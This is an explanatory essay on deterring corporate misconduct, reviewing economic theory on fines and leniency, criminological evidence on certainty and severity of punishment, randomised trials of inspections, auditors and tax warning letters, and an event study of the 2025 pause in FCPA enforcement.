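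American policy has moved towards larger discounts. Since May 2025 the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and put things right. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have gone further with a programme for financial crimes. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2026), a company that qualifies pays no financial penalty, and it can qualify even if the press has already reported the misconduct. It must still make reasonable efforts to compensate victims.

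This is hard to justify even on the theory that favours discounts. Arlen and Kraakman would still charge the company several times the harm if most such offences go undetected, and a confession to something already in the newspapers adds little to detection. Coffee, in *Crime and the Corporation*, would grant leniency only for conduct that adds to deterrence. Admati and colleagues would rather make monitoring compulsory. American power plants, for example, must report their emissions of key pollutants every hour or face a penalty.

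### Why firms comply when fines are low

The theory predicts frequent law-breaking wherever inspections are rare and fines are small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American pollution control did not seem to fit this prediction. Regulators seldom inspected most plants and rarely fined those they caught breaking the rules, yet the plants were thought to comply most of the time.

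His explanation was that regulators take a firm's past violations into account. In his model, they keep two lists. They inspect firms on the ordinary list occasionally and don't fine them, but a firm caught breaking the rules moves to a second list, where inspections are frequent and violations lead to fines. It can return to the ordinary list only by complying.

Suppose compliance costs a firm $100,000 a year. On the strict list, regulators inspect half the firms each year and fine violators $150,000, so a violator expects to pay $75,000. In any single year, then, violating is cheaper than complying. But a firm that keeps violating stays on the strict list and keeps paying an average of $75,000 a year. If it complies, it has a chance of returning to the ordinary list, where it can violate without a fine. Suppose also that each year regulators catch 30 percent of violators on the ordinary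 list and move them to the strict one, and release 15 percent of complying firms from the strict list. A firm that violates on the ordinary list and complies on the strict one will spend two thirds of its time on the strict list. This strategy costs it about $67,000 a year on average, less than always violating or always complying.

The firm therefore complies two thirds of the time and never pays a fine, even though the expected fine never exceeds the cost of compliance. An outsider looking at the records might conclude that the firm was law-abiding by nature.

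The model does not explain full compliance, because the firm goes back to violating whenever the regulator relaxes. It also depends on regulators keeping good records and following up on them. Rare inspections miss violations, so compliance may have been lower than it seemed. Still, Harrington's argument shows that the average fine is a poor measure of the threat a firm faces.

### Punishing the company and the people in it

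The manager–shareholder problem is a reason to punish individuals, but this probably won't be enough when firms can indemnify them. Most of the writers discussed here would punish both the individual and the firm. Coffee's reasons in 1981 were partly practical. The same evidence, and often the same trial, can serve for both, and each defendant has a reason to testify against the other in exchange for a lighter sentence. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, reaches the same conclusion from economic theory. The company is usually best placed to find the culprit, but the culprit has little to fear unless somebody hands him over, and the company will do that only if it has something to lose.

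Arlen and Kornhauser argue that punishment can also deter without relying on fear. In their view, punishing a company expresses society's condemnation of what it did, and this can deter employees who want to think of themselves as decent people. They draw on psychological research to argue that people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and readily find reasons why the choice that benefits them is also acceptable.

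Companies can make those reasons easier to find. An employer can present a violation as loyalty to the team, leave staff too busy to think about it, or divide a decision among so many people that nobody feels guilty. If it keeps a high earner who broke the rules, everyone learns that the company does not take the rules seriously. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that outside condemnation will have little effect unless the company supports it, and that the company will support it only if it cannot profit from the offence. They therefore want large rewards for companies that report crimes and identify the people responsible. But they oppose letting a company escape liability for having a good compliance programme, since the programme is only a small part of what influences its staff.

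This argument is plausible, and unlike the simple model, it explains why it might matter whether a penalty is a criminal fine or a civil payment of the same size. Many economists think it does not matter. But the argument combines general findings about human psychology with assumptions about how companies work, and it does not by itself show that convicting a company changes what employees elsewhere do. One could also accept all of it and still agree with Admati and her colleagues that the rewards for reporting have become too generous.

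### May managers treat a fine as a price?

If a fine is a price, a manager might reasonably ask whether it is worth paying. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars of law and economics, answered in a 1982 article that managers "not only may but also should" break regulatory laws when doing so is profitable. They made an exception for violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. In their view, the penalty a legislature chooses shows how much it wants companies to sacrifice to obey, so a company that spends more than this on compliance is wasting resources.

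Becker had already described how this might work in competition law, where he proposed fining companies for the harm their agreements do. If economists are right that such agreements are harmful on balance, companies would give them up. They would keep any that do more good than harm and pay the fine, which would compensate society. Officials would not have to decide in advance which agreements were harmful on balance.

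The argument has some force for minor rules. A delivery firm that parks illegally for two minutes and pays the ticket has probably done nothing terrible, and complete obedience to every regulation might cost more than anybody intended. But the argument assumes that fines equal h/p, and there is little reason to think they do. In the emissions example, the fine should have been $450 million. If it is $300 million, the company expects to pay $100 million, so it will go ahead, gaining $120 million before the fine and doing $150 million of harm. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. A manager who assumes that the fine already reflects this is relying on a calculation that probably nobody has made.

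A company can also reduce its expected penalty by hiding its violations, which lowers p, the probability of being caught, or by lobbying for a lower maximum fine. The penalties companies pay are therefore weak evidence of how much breaking the rules is worth to them.

Other critics reject the idea that a penalty is a price. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which a person pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which he suffers for doing something forbidden. A legislature that only wanted companies to pay for pollution could tax it. Cynthia Williams argued in 1998 that treating regulation as a set of prices misunderstands what citizens are doing when they prohibit something. People who see a fine as a price may also feel freer to break the rule and pay, as parents seem to have done when day-care centres began to charge for late collection.

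American company law mostly supports the critics' view. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, does not allow directors to knowingly break the law, even if they sincerely expect the company to profit. Even Milton Friedman, in his 1970 essay on the duty to make money, added the condition that managers conform to the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". But the people who can enforce directors' duties are mainly shareholders, who have little reason to sue over a violation that made them richer.

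Easterbrook and Fischel's advice to managers is therefore poor, but it may still describe how some of them behave. Admati and colleagues show what can happen if it does. In their example, a company pays a fixed fine if its misconduct exceeds a legal limit. When regulators make the limit slightly stricter, the company reduces its misconduct to stay just within it. But if they tighten the limit too far without raising the fine, complying costs the company more than the fine. It then pays the fine and returns to the level of misconduct it would have chosen with no law.

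## Evidence from individuals: certainty and severity of punishment

In Becker's simplest model, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. Most tests of this idea concern individuals, such as car thieves, drunk drivers and taxpayers. These people both decide whether to offend and bear the penalty, so the results provide a baseline for companies, where a manager decides and the shareholders pay the fine.

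Criminologists distinguish between the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. The main reviews largely agree about certainty and severity. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, concluded that a greater police presence consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences.

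Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, narrows the claim about certainty to the chance of being caught. If police catch 20 percent of burglars, courts convict half of those, and judges send half of the convicted to prison, a burglar has a 5 percent chance of prison. Doubling any of the three figures would raise that to 10 percent, but nearly all the evidence of deterrence concerns the first. The chance of being caught may matter so much because people can lose their job and their family's respect after an arrest, whatever a court decides later.

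Researchers know much less about the speed of punishment. It is hard to measure. Its effect is unclear even in theory, because an offender may want to get a prison sentence over with. But anyone would rather pay a fine later, and fines are the usual penalty for companies. A company that earns 7 percent a year on its money can cover a $100 million fine due in ten years by setting aside $51 million today.

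### More police

Cities with a lot of crime hire a lot of police, so simply comparing cities can make police look useless or even harmful. To get round this, researchers look for events that changed the number of police for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, for example, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robberies rose sharply, but fraud changed less.

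The best-known modern case began on 18 July 1994, when a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government ordered police to guard Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. It chose these places because of terrorism, not car theft, so Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, could treat the order as a natural experiment. They counted car thefts from April to December on 876 city blocks, 37 of which contained a guarded building. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75 percent relative to blocks more than two away. Blocks one or two away showed no benefit. Locking up thieves would have reduced thefts on every block, so the economists attributed the difference to deterrence.

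Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in a reanalysis also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, doubted this because thieves might have moved to nearby blocks, guard duty might have left other streets with fewer police, and a parking ban outside the guarded buildings might have left fewer cars to steal. They separated the unguarded blocks into those within three blocks of a guarded building and those further away. They then compared blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same record of thefts before the attack. On this comparison, the guarded blocks did no better than the distant ones, while the nearby blocks got worse, by about 13 thefts a month across 218 blocks.

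Thieves moving round the corner can't account for all of that increase. By the original estimate, the guards prevented about 0.08 thefts per block each month, or three a month across all 37 blocks, which is far fewer than the 13 that would have had to move. Thinner patrols nearby may have contributed. Donohue and his colleagues say that the data do not support a firm conclusion, and the 75 percent figure now looks fragile.

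Evidence from outside Buenos Aires also suggests that police deter crime. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd had police roughly double their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls to the police about crime fell by between 6 and 13 percent. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of this kind of policing. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and there was no sign that much crime had moved to nearby areas. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being where potential offenders can see them, and much less by making arrests afterwards.

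### Longer sentences

Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies face at least 25 years in prison for a third. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one and had stood trial for a second but were convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were similar in age, race and time spent in prison. Nagin reports that arrests were about 20 percent lower in the group with two strikes. The effect is real, but it took a very severe threat to produce it, and Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

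Other studies found even smaller effects. Penalties in Florida rise abruptly on an offender's eighteenth birthday, when adult courts take over. David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a tiny fall in offending at that age, which could easily have been due to chance. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young American men do notice such a change. When they reached the age of adult responsibility, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

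Severity does seem to matter in some settings. In 2006 Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners who had up to three years left to serve. Anyone who committed another serious enough crime within five years would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two prisoners with the same original sentence could therefore face different threats only because they had entered prison on different dates. Francesco Drago, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova estimated in 2009 that each extra month of threatened prison made a former prisoner 1.3 percent less likely to reoffend. Those who faced an extra month had also served a month less of their original sentence, so the estimate may combine the effects of the threat and of the shorter time in prison.

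Benjamin Hansen (2015) studied drunk drivers in Washington State, where the legal limit for blood alcohol is 0.08 percent and penalties are heavier from 0.15 percent. Drivers who test just above either threshold are much like those who test just below it, except for their punishment. Drivers just above the first threshold were up to 2 percentage points, or 17 percent, less likely to drink and drive again, and crossing the second reduced the risk by about another percentage point. This is specific deterrence, although some drivers may have been responding to the threat of a heavier penalty for a second conviction rather than to the punishment they had already received.

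These results are compatible if each addition to a punishment deters less than the one before, which is how Nagin interprets the evidence. A few days in jail can be a serious threat to someone who would otherwise go free. In a trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay. But someone who rarely thinks beyond next month may see little difference between twenty years in prison and twenty-five.

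Being imprisoned does not seem to deter people much from reoffending either. Nagin and two colleagues found that, compared with penalties such as probation, prison had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it. According to Doleac's *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, half of released prisoners in the United States are back in prison within three years. That figure alone does not show what they would have done without prison, but it gives little reason to expect strong specific deterrence.

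### What the tax office already knows

Tax evasion resembles corporate crime more than car theft does, because the offender hides it in paperwork and no victim notices. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested what limits tax evasion in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

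The audits showed that Danes evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the tax office, and on 37 percent of the income that only they reported themselves. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, according to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, so these rates imply that Danes hid about 2 percent of their total income.

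Danes declare more of the income that others report to the tax office than of the income nobody else reports. A teacher who also gives private lessons, for example, must by law declare both her salary and her lesson fees. Her school reports her salary, so a computer can spot the difference if she leaves it off her return. Nobody reports the fees, so an auditor would have to look for them. If honesty or a general fear of penalties explained why Danes pay, people should declare both kinds of income about equally well. The best explanation for the gap is that the tax office already has information on only one of them. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* likewise attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance.

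There are some reasons for caution. People with a lot of unreported income, such as the self-employed, may differ from salaried employees in other ways. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so the true rate of evasion may be above 37 percent.

Fear still had some effect where cheating was possible. People who had been audited declared more of their own income the next year, and so did people who received a threatening letter. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters worked better when they stated a higher chance of an audit. One could therefore call third-party reporting an extreme case of certainty, since a false return is almost certain to be detected. But the government achieved this certainty by collecting information from third parties, which is a different policy from hiring more auditors or prosecuting more taxpayers.

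### A fine that increased lateness

The standard example of a penalty that backfired is the fine that Israeli day-care centres introduced for parents who collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, calculated from the study's data.

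| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have learned from the fine that the centre would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels. The contract did not say what would happen if a parent was often late, so they might previously have feared that the centre would expel their child. Alternatively, parents may have felt at first that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and later that they were buying a service. This second explanation is harder to reconcile with their continued lateness after the fine was removed.

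The fine was also very low. Babysitters in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data themselves, complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers (reproduced on the economics website Econlib in 2005). In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres, this time recording each family's lateness and getting the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call them. Lateness rose again and did not fall when the fine ended. It increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. This answers part of the criticism, but the same two economists ran both studies. In online surveys about an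 imaginary day-care centre, people have said that a fine would make them more punctual, but people do not always do what they say they would.

Even if the result is sound, it concerns a small charge for something that no law forbade. Managers who falsify accounts already know that doing so is illegal and could lead to prison. The closest parallel in regulation is probably a new law that no regulator has yet enforced. If the first penalty is trivial, companies that had feared something worse may relax, as the parents seem to have done.

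### From people to companies

Longer sentences have only a weak deterrent effect on individuals, but larger fines might deter companies more, up to the point where a company could not pay. As Sutherland argued, companies calculate more than burglars do. The evidence on severity also comes largely from adding years to sentences that were already long, whereas many corporate fines are small compared with the gain from breaking the rules. Raising a fine from $3 million to $300 million is more like introducing a punishment than extending one.

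The findings on policing are harder to apply to organisations. A visible police officer deters thieves, but he cannot see a false entry in a ledger, and fraud changed less than theft when Denmark lost its police. A thief also risks being punished himself, whereas a manager may escape the consequences when a regulator catches her company.

Third-party reporting depends less on who pays the penalty, because it makes the violation hard to hide. It should work for companies too, if the third party is independent. The Danish tax office gets its figures from employers and banks, which usually have little to gain from helping a taxpayer cheat, whereas Enron's auditor did not have this independence.

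## Randomised trials of inspections, audits and warnings to firms

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. Suppose they visit the 100 most dangerous warehouses in a city, which average eight injuries a year, and the visits bring the average down to seven. The warehouses they didn't visit average three. Comparing the two groups would suggest that inspections more than double injuries. Comparing the same warehouses before and after a visit overstates the benefit, because inspectors often come after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whether they come or not.

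Researchers comparing inspected and uninspected firms can adjust for size, industry and record, but not for an unrecorded tip from an employee. According to the *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even adjusted comparisons can be highly inaccurate. Choosing at random which warehouses to inspect avoids this problem, because the two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including whatever nobody recorded. A later difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the inspections.

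### Safety inspections in the United States

California's workplace safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random from industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 workplaces that had received such an inspection with 409 similar ones that had not. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The study found no change in employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

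The study falls slightly short of a true randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to pick their own comparison firms, matched on industry and region. Some of these may also have been drawn and then skipped, because inspectors had some discretion. The US Department of Labor classed the study as nonexperimental for this reason and rated its evidence as moderate. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so any bias is probably small.

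The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery for which they did have the list. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used the lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA drew had 3 percent fewer serious injuries (ones that kept someone off work) over the year of the draw and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of them, so an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries. Each inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury prevented, excluding what employers spent.

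If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, slightly above the usual cut-off of 5 percent. The true effect may be larger than 4 percent, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the workplaces it had not drawn for inspection. The Californian study counted all injury claims and the federal one only serious injuries, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the federal trial's smaller estimate deserves more weight, because its sample was sixteen times as large and it had a proper comparison group. Neither study found that inspections harmed the businesses.

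### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Safety inspectors work for the government, but many rules rely on private auditors whom the regulated company can replace. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. The Indian state of Gujarat has used this arrangement for pollution since 1996. Plants that could pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

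Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. About half, chosen by lot, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
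- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, with about $1,050 for the most accurate half of auditors and $700 for the least accurate quarter.

The old system was producing fiction. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost some $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The engineers also checked some plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors put 7 percent of these plants over the legal limit, and the engineers put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good:

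| Share of soot and dust readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | Plant chooses and pays auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29 percent of readings. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so it is unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest auditors.

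About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

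The share of pollution readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which often remained over the limit. This is probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10 percent of cases when its inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70 percent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A truthful report therefore put mainly the worst offenders at risk of punishment. The better information seems to have reduced pollution because it exposed plants to a real penalty, and only where that penalty was likely.

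The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Assigning auditors to plants at random would probably not have been enough on its own, because an auditor on a low fee could still have skipped the measurements. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

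### Why twice as many inspections did so little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial that the same team ran in Gujarat alongside the first. The regulator doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra visits also went to plants within that group at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute the weak result to poor targeting of the random inspections, rather than to inspections themselves. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose.

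Suppose, for example, that a regulator oversees 100 plants, five of them flagrant polluters. It already visits those five ten times a year each and the other 95 about once. If it adds 100 visits at random, about five will go to the flagrant polluters, raising their total from 50 to 55. The other 95 will go to plants that are clean or only slightly over the limit, where a violation would probably bring no more than a letter. Total visits rise by more than two thirds, but the threat to the plants that do most of the damage barely changes.

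Using a simulation from a model fitted to the trial's data, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits to plants the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate depends on the model being roughly right. They also found that inspectors made good use of what they knew but had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

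When a trial chooses which workplaces to inspect by lottery, researchers can measure the effect of a visit, but inspectors can't use their judgement about where to go, which may be much of what makes inspections useful. OSHA's lottery partly avoided this problem by drawing only from workplaces that already had high injury rates.

### Tax letters and the paper trail

Tax authorities can test threats more cheaply by posting letters. The largest such trial on firms took place in Chile and concerned value added tax (VAT), which a firm pays on the difference between its sales and its purchases. When a baker buys flour from a miller, he wants a receipt because declaring the purchase lowers his tax. The sale then appears in both firms' books, which an auditor can compare. But a customer who buys bread has no use for a receipt, so the baker can more easily leave that sale out of his books.

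*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested whether VAT records deter evasion. The Chilean tax authority sent randomly chosen firms a letter saying that it was monitoring them and might audit them. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, 102,031 firms received this letter. They paid about 7.6 percent more VAT than firms that received no letter, though the effect had almost disappeared by the eighteenth month.

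The extra payments came much more from sales to consumers than from sales to other firms. Pomeranz infers that firms had been hiding few of their sales to other firms, because the records of those sales already deterred them. If they had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat of an audit should have raised payments more on sales to other firms, since an audit is more likely to catch a hidden sale when the buyer has a record of it. Danish taxpayers similarly rarely hid income that somebody else reported. In Chile, though, most of the records were in handwritten books that officials could see only during an audit.

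A second experiment tested whether the effect spread to firms' trading partners. The authority took a group of firms it suspected of evasion and warned a random half that an audit was coming. It later audited 1,527 firms from the whole group and recorded whom they traded with. The warned firms' suppliers began to pay more tax, but their customers did not. This is consistent with the warned firms starting to insist on proper receipts, which exposed their suppliers' sales. Records alone had not kept these firms honest, so records seem to need a credible threat of an audit to deter evasion.

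Authorities can also use letters to reveal what they already know about a firm. In *Leveraging Trading Networks to Improve Tax Compliance* (2023), Almunia, Henning and colleagues sent firms in Uganda lists of mismatches between their past returns and those of their trading partners. About 24 percent corrected their returns, compared with 1.8 percent of firms that received no list.

### Do firms weigh the odds?

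If Becker's theory is right, a firm's response to a warning should depend on the chance of being caught. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2021) tested this in Uruguay in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, working with the tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. One version stated the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty for evasion. To vary these figures without lying, the researchers calculated them for each letter from a different random sample of 50 similar firms. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2 to 25 percent, and the stated penalty from 15 to 68 percent of the unpaid tax.

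The letter with audit figures raised firms' VAT payments by 7 percent in the first year, compared with a neutral letter. The effect was half as large in the second year and could have been chance. Firms told of a high audit probability or a heavy penalty did not pay noticeably more than firms told of lower figures.

In a survey nine months after the letters, firms that had received no audit figures put the chance of an audit at 41 percent on average, while those that had received them put it at 35 percent. The true chance was about 12 percent. The letter seems to have made firms think an audit less likely and pay more tax anyway. However, this comparison covered only about 500 firms, and many respondents answered exactly 50 percent, which can mean they had no idea. Leaving out those answers, the average guess was still 32 percent.

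The expected penalties were too low to make evasion unprofitable. A firm that hid $100 of tax had a 12 percent chance of having to pay about $131, an expected cost of around $15. Even at the 41 percent chance that firms believed they faced, the expected cost was only $53. A firm that considered only these amounts would have evaded all the tax it could, yet the estimated rate of VAT evasion in Uruguay was 26 percent. Bergolo and colleagues suggest that the mention of an audit frightens owners, who then react to the fear and ignore the odds. A letter about the schools and police cars that unpaid taxes could buy also raised payments, by 5 percent, but its effect had disappeared by the second year.

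The evidence that firms ignore the probability of an audit is weaker when that probability is high. In a separate part of the trial, about 4,000 firms that the authority considered risky learned that they had either a 25 or a 50 percent chance of an audit the next year. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups and called the estimated effect small. But their estimate implies that the 50 percent group paid about 5 percent more VAT than the 25 percent group, which is not much less than the effect of the main letter. The trial was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

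In *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance*, Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) report a trial in Bulgaria on a tax that firms evade by paying part of their staff's wages in cash. Employer and employee both save money this way, so neither has a reason to record the payment. Firms received letters stating a 1, 10, 40 or 60 percent chance of an audit in the coming months, and the tax authority then audited them at those rates. The 60 percent letter raised payroll tax by about 5 percent compared with a neutral letter. The effects of the 1 and 10 percent letters faded after four months, while those of the 40 and 60 percent letters lasted longer. Letters stating a high chance of an audit also worked better than a warning that gave no figure.

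Doerrenberg and colleagues present this as evidence against the Uruguayan finding. It calls for some caution because only 650 firms in the main analysis received the 60 percent letter. The researchers also discovered after sending the letters that many firms shared an e-mail address, probably an accountant's. They left those firms out of the main analysis but report similar results with them included.

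The results of the two trials may conflict less than they seem to. Firms in Bulgaria also greatly overestimated the risk, putting the chance of some kind of inspection at 47 percent when it was about 6 percent a year. Letters that stated odds far below 47 percent still raised payments for a while, as in Uruguay. Firms seem to react to any reminder that audits exist and to take little notice of whether the chance is 5 or 15 percent. A chance of 50 or 60 percent may be different, because a firm that expects an audit within months has a practical reason to put its books in order. If so, a regulator gains little from publicising a small rise in its inspection rate, and may gain more by telling a few firms that it will probably visit them soon.

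### How far these results reach

Inspections and warnings changed what firms did in most of these trials, usually by less than 10 percent. The reform of auditors' pay changed the reports much more than it changed the pollution. It also has the widest potential use, because companies choose and pay their auditors in many other markets, including financial accounting. But a financial auditor may need years to learn a large client's books, so assigning a new one at random every year could make audits worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

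Most of the firms were small or medium-sized. The Gujarat plants had less than about $2 million of capital, and the Uruguayan firms paid an average of $11,800 a year in tax. In such firms, the owner often decides whether to break the law and also pays the penalty. The Uruguayan trial excluded larger firms, partly because a letter might not reach the decision-maker. The trials therefore provide little evidence about companies where a manager can earn a bonus by breaking the law while the shareholders pay the fine.

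Randomised trials can also miss part of the effect of enforcement, because they compare firms that inspectors visited with firms that they might have visited. If the inspectorate's existence makes both groups more careful, the difference between them will not include that effect. The safety trials therefore measure the effect of being inspected but leave out most general deterrence, so they may understate the effect of abolishing inspections. The tax letters come closer to measuring the effect of a threat, but only an additional threat to firms that already knew about audits. Few of the trials followed firms for more than two years, and in Chile and Uruguay the effects were fading by then.

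No trial in this section concerns large-scale fraud by a powerful company, and such a trial would be very hard to run. Injuries and tax payments occur in every firm and leave a record, so a few thousand firms are enough to detect a change of a few percent. Suppose instead that one large company in a hundred commits a major fraud each year, and that a new kind of inspection would halve that rate. With 500 companies in each group, researchers would expect five frauds a year without the inspections and two or three with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would also have to find the frauds, including those in uninspected companies.

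## What happens when enforcement is strengthened or withdrawn

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days. The 1977 Act forbids American companies, and foreign companies listed in the United States, to bribe foreign officials. The order left the law and its penalties unchanged but made enforcement much less likely. It therefore created a natural experiment on the threat of punishment, involving very large companies.

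### What investors expected

Companies pay bribes in secret, so nobody could see directly how they responded to the order, but their share prices moved the same day. Economists estimate what news was worth to a company using an event study, which compares how its shares moved with a prediction of how they would have moved without the news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2 percent when comparable shares rise 1 percent. If comparable shares rise 0.5 percent on the day of the news, the company's shares should rise 0.6 percent. If the company's shares rise 1.3 percent instead, the extra 0.7 percentage points is the "abnormal return", which measures the effect of the news provided nothing else set the company apart that day.

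Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, studied 261 companies that had faced a case or investigation under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) and whose shares traded in the United States. They expected investors to see these companies as the most likely future targets, partly because many had faced more than one case. On the day of the order pausing FCPA enforcement, the companies' shares rose by an average of 0.69 percentage points more than predicted, which added about $39 billion to their combined value.

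The conclusion depends on a comparison with 236 companies of similar size, in similar industries and with similar foreign operations, that had never faced an FCPA case. Trump had argued that the law put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. If investors thought it burdened multinationals in general, these companies should have gained too, but their shares moved about as predicted. Twelve companies with a disclosed investigation under way gained the most, beating the prediction by 4.2 points over the week.

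Other news could have affected the result. The past targets had also done better than predicted on 4 February, when Pam Bondi took office as attorney general, and on 5 February, when she told prosecutors to focus on drug cartels and international criminal organisations. But the comparison companies also gained on 4 February, so Crippa and colleagues interpret those early gains as a response to a generally softer line on business. Trump also raised tariffs on steel and aluminium on the day of the pause, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups, because they came from the same mix of industries.

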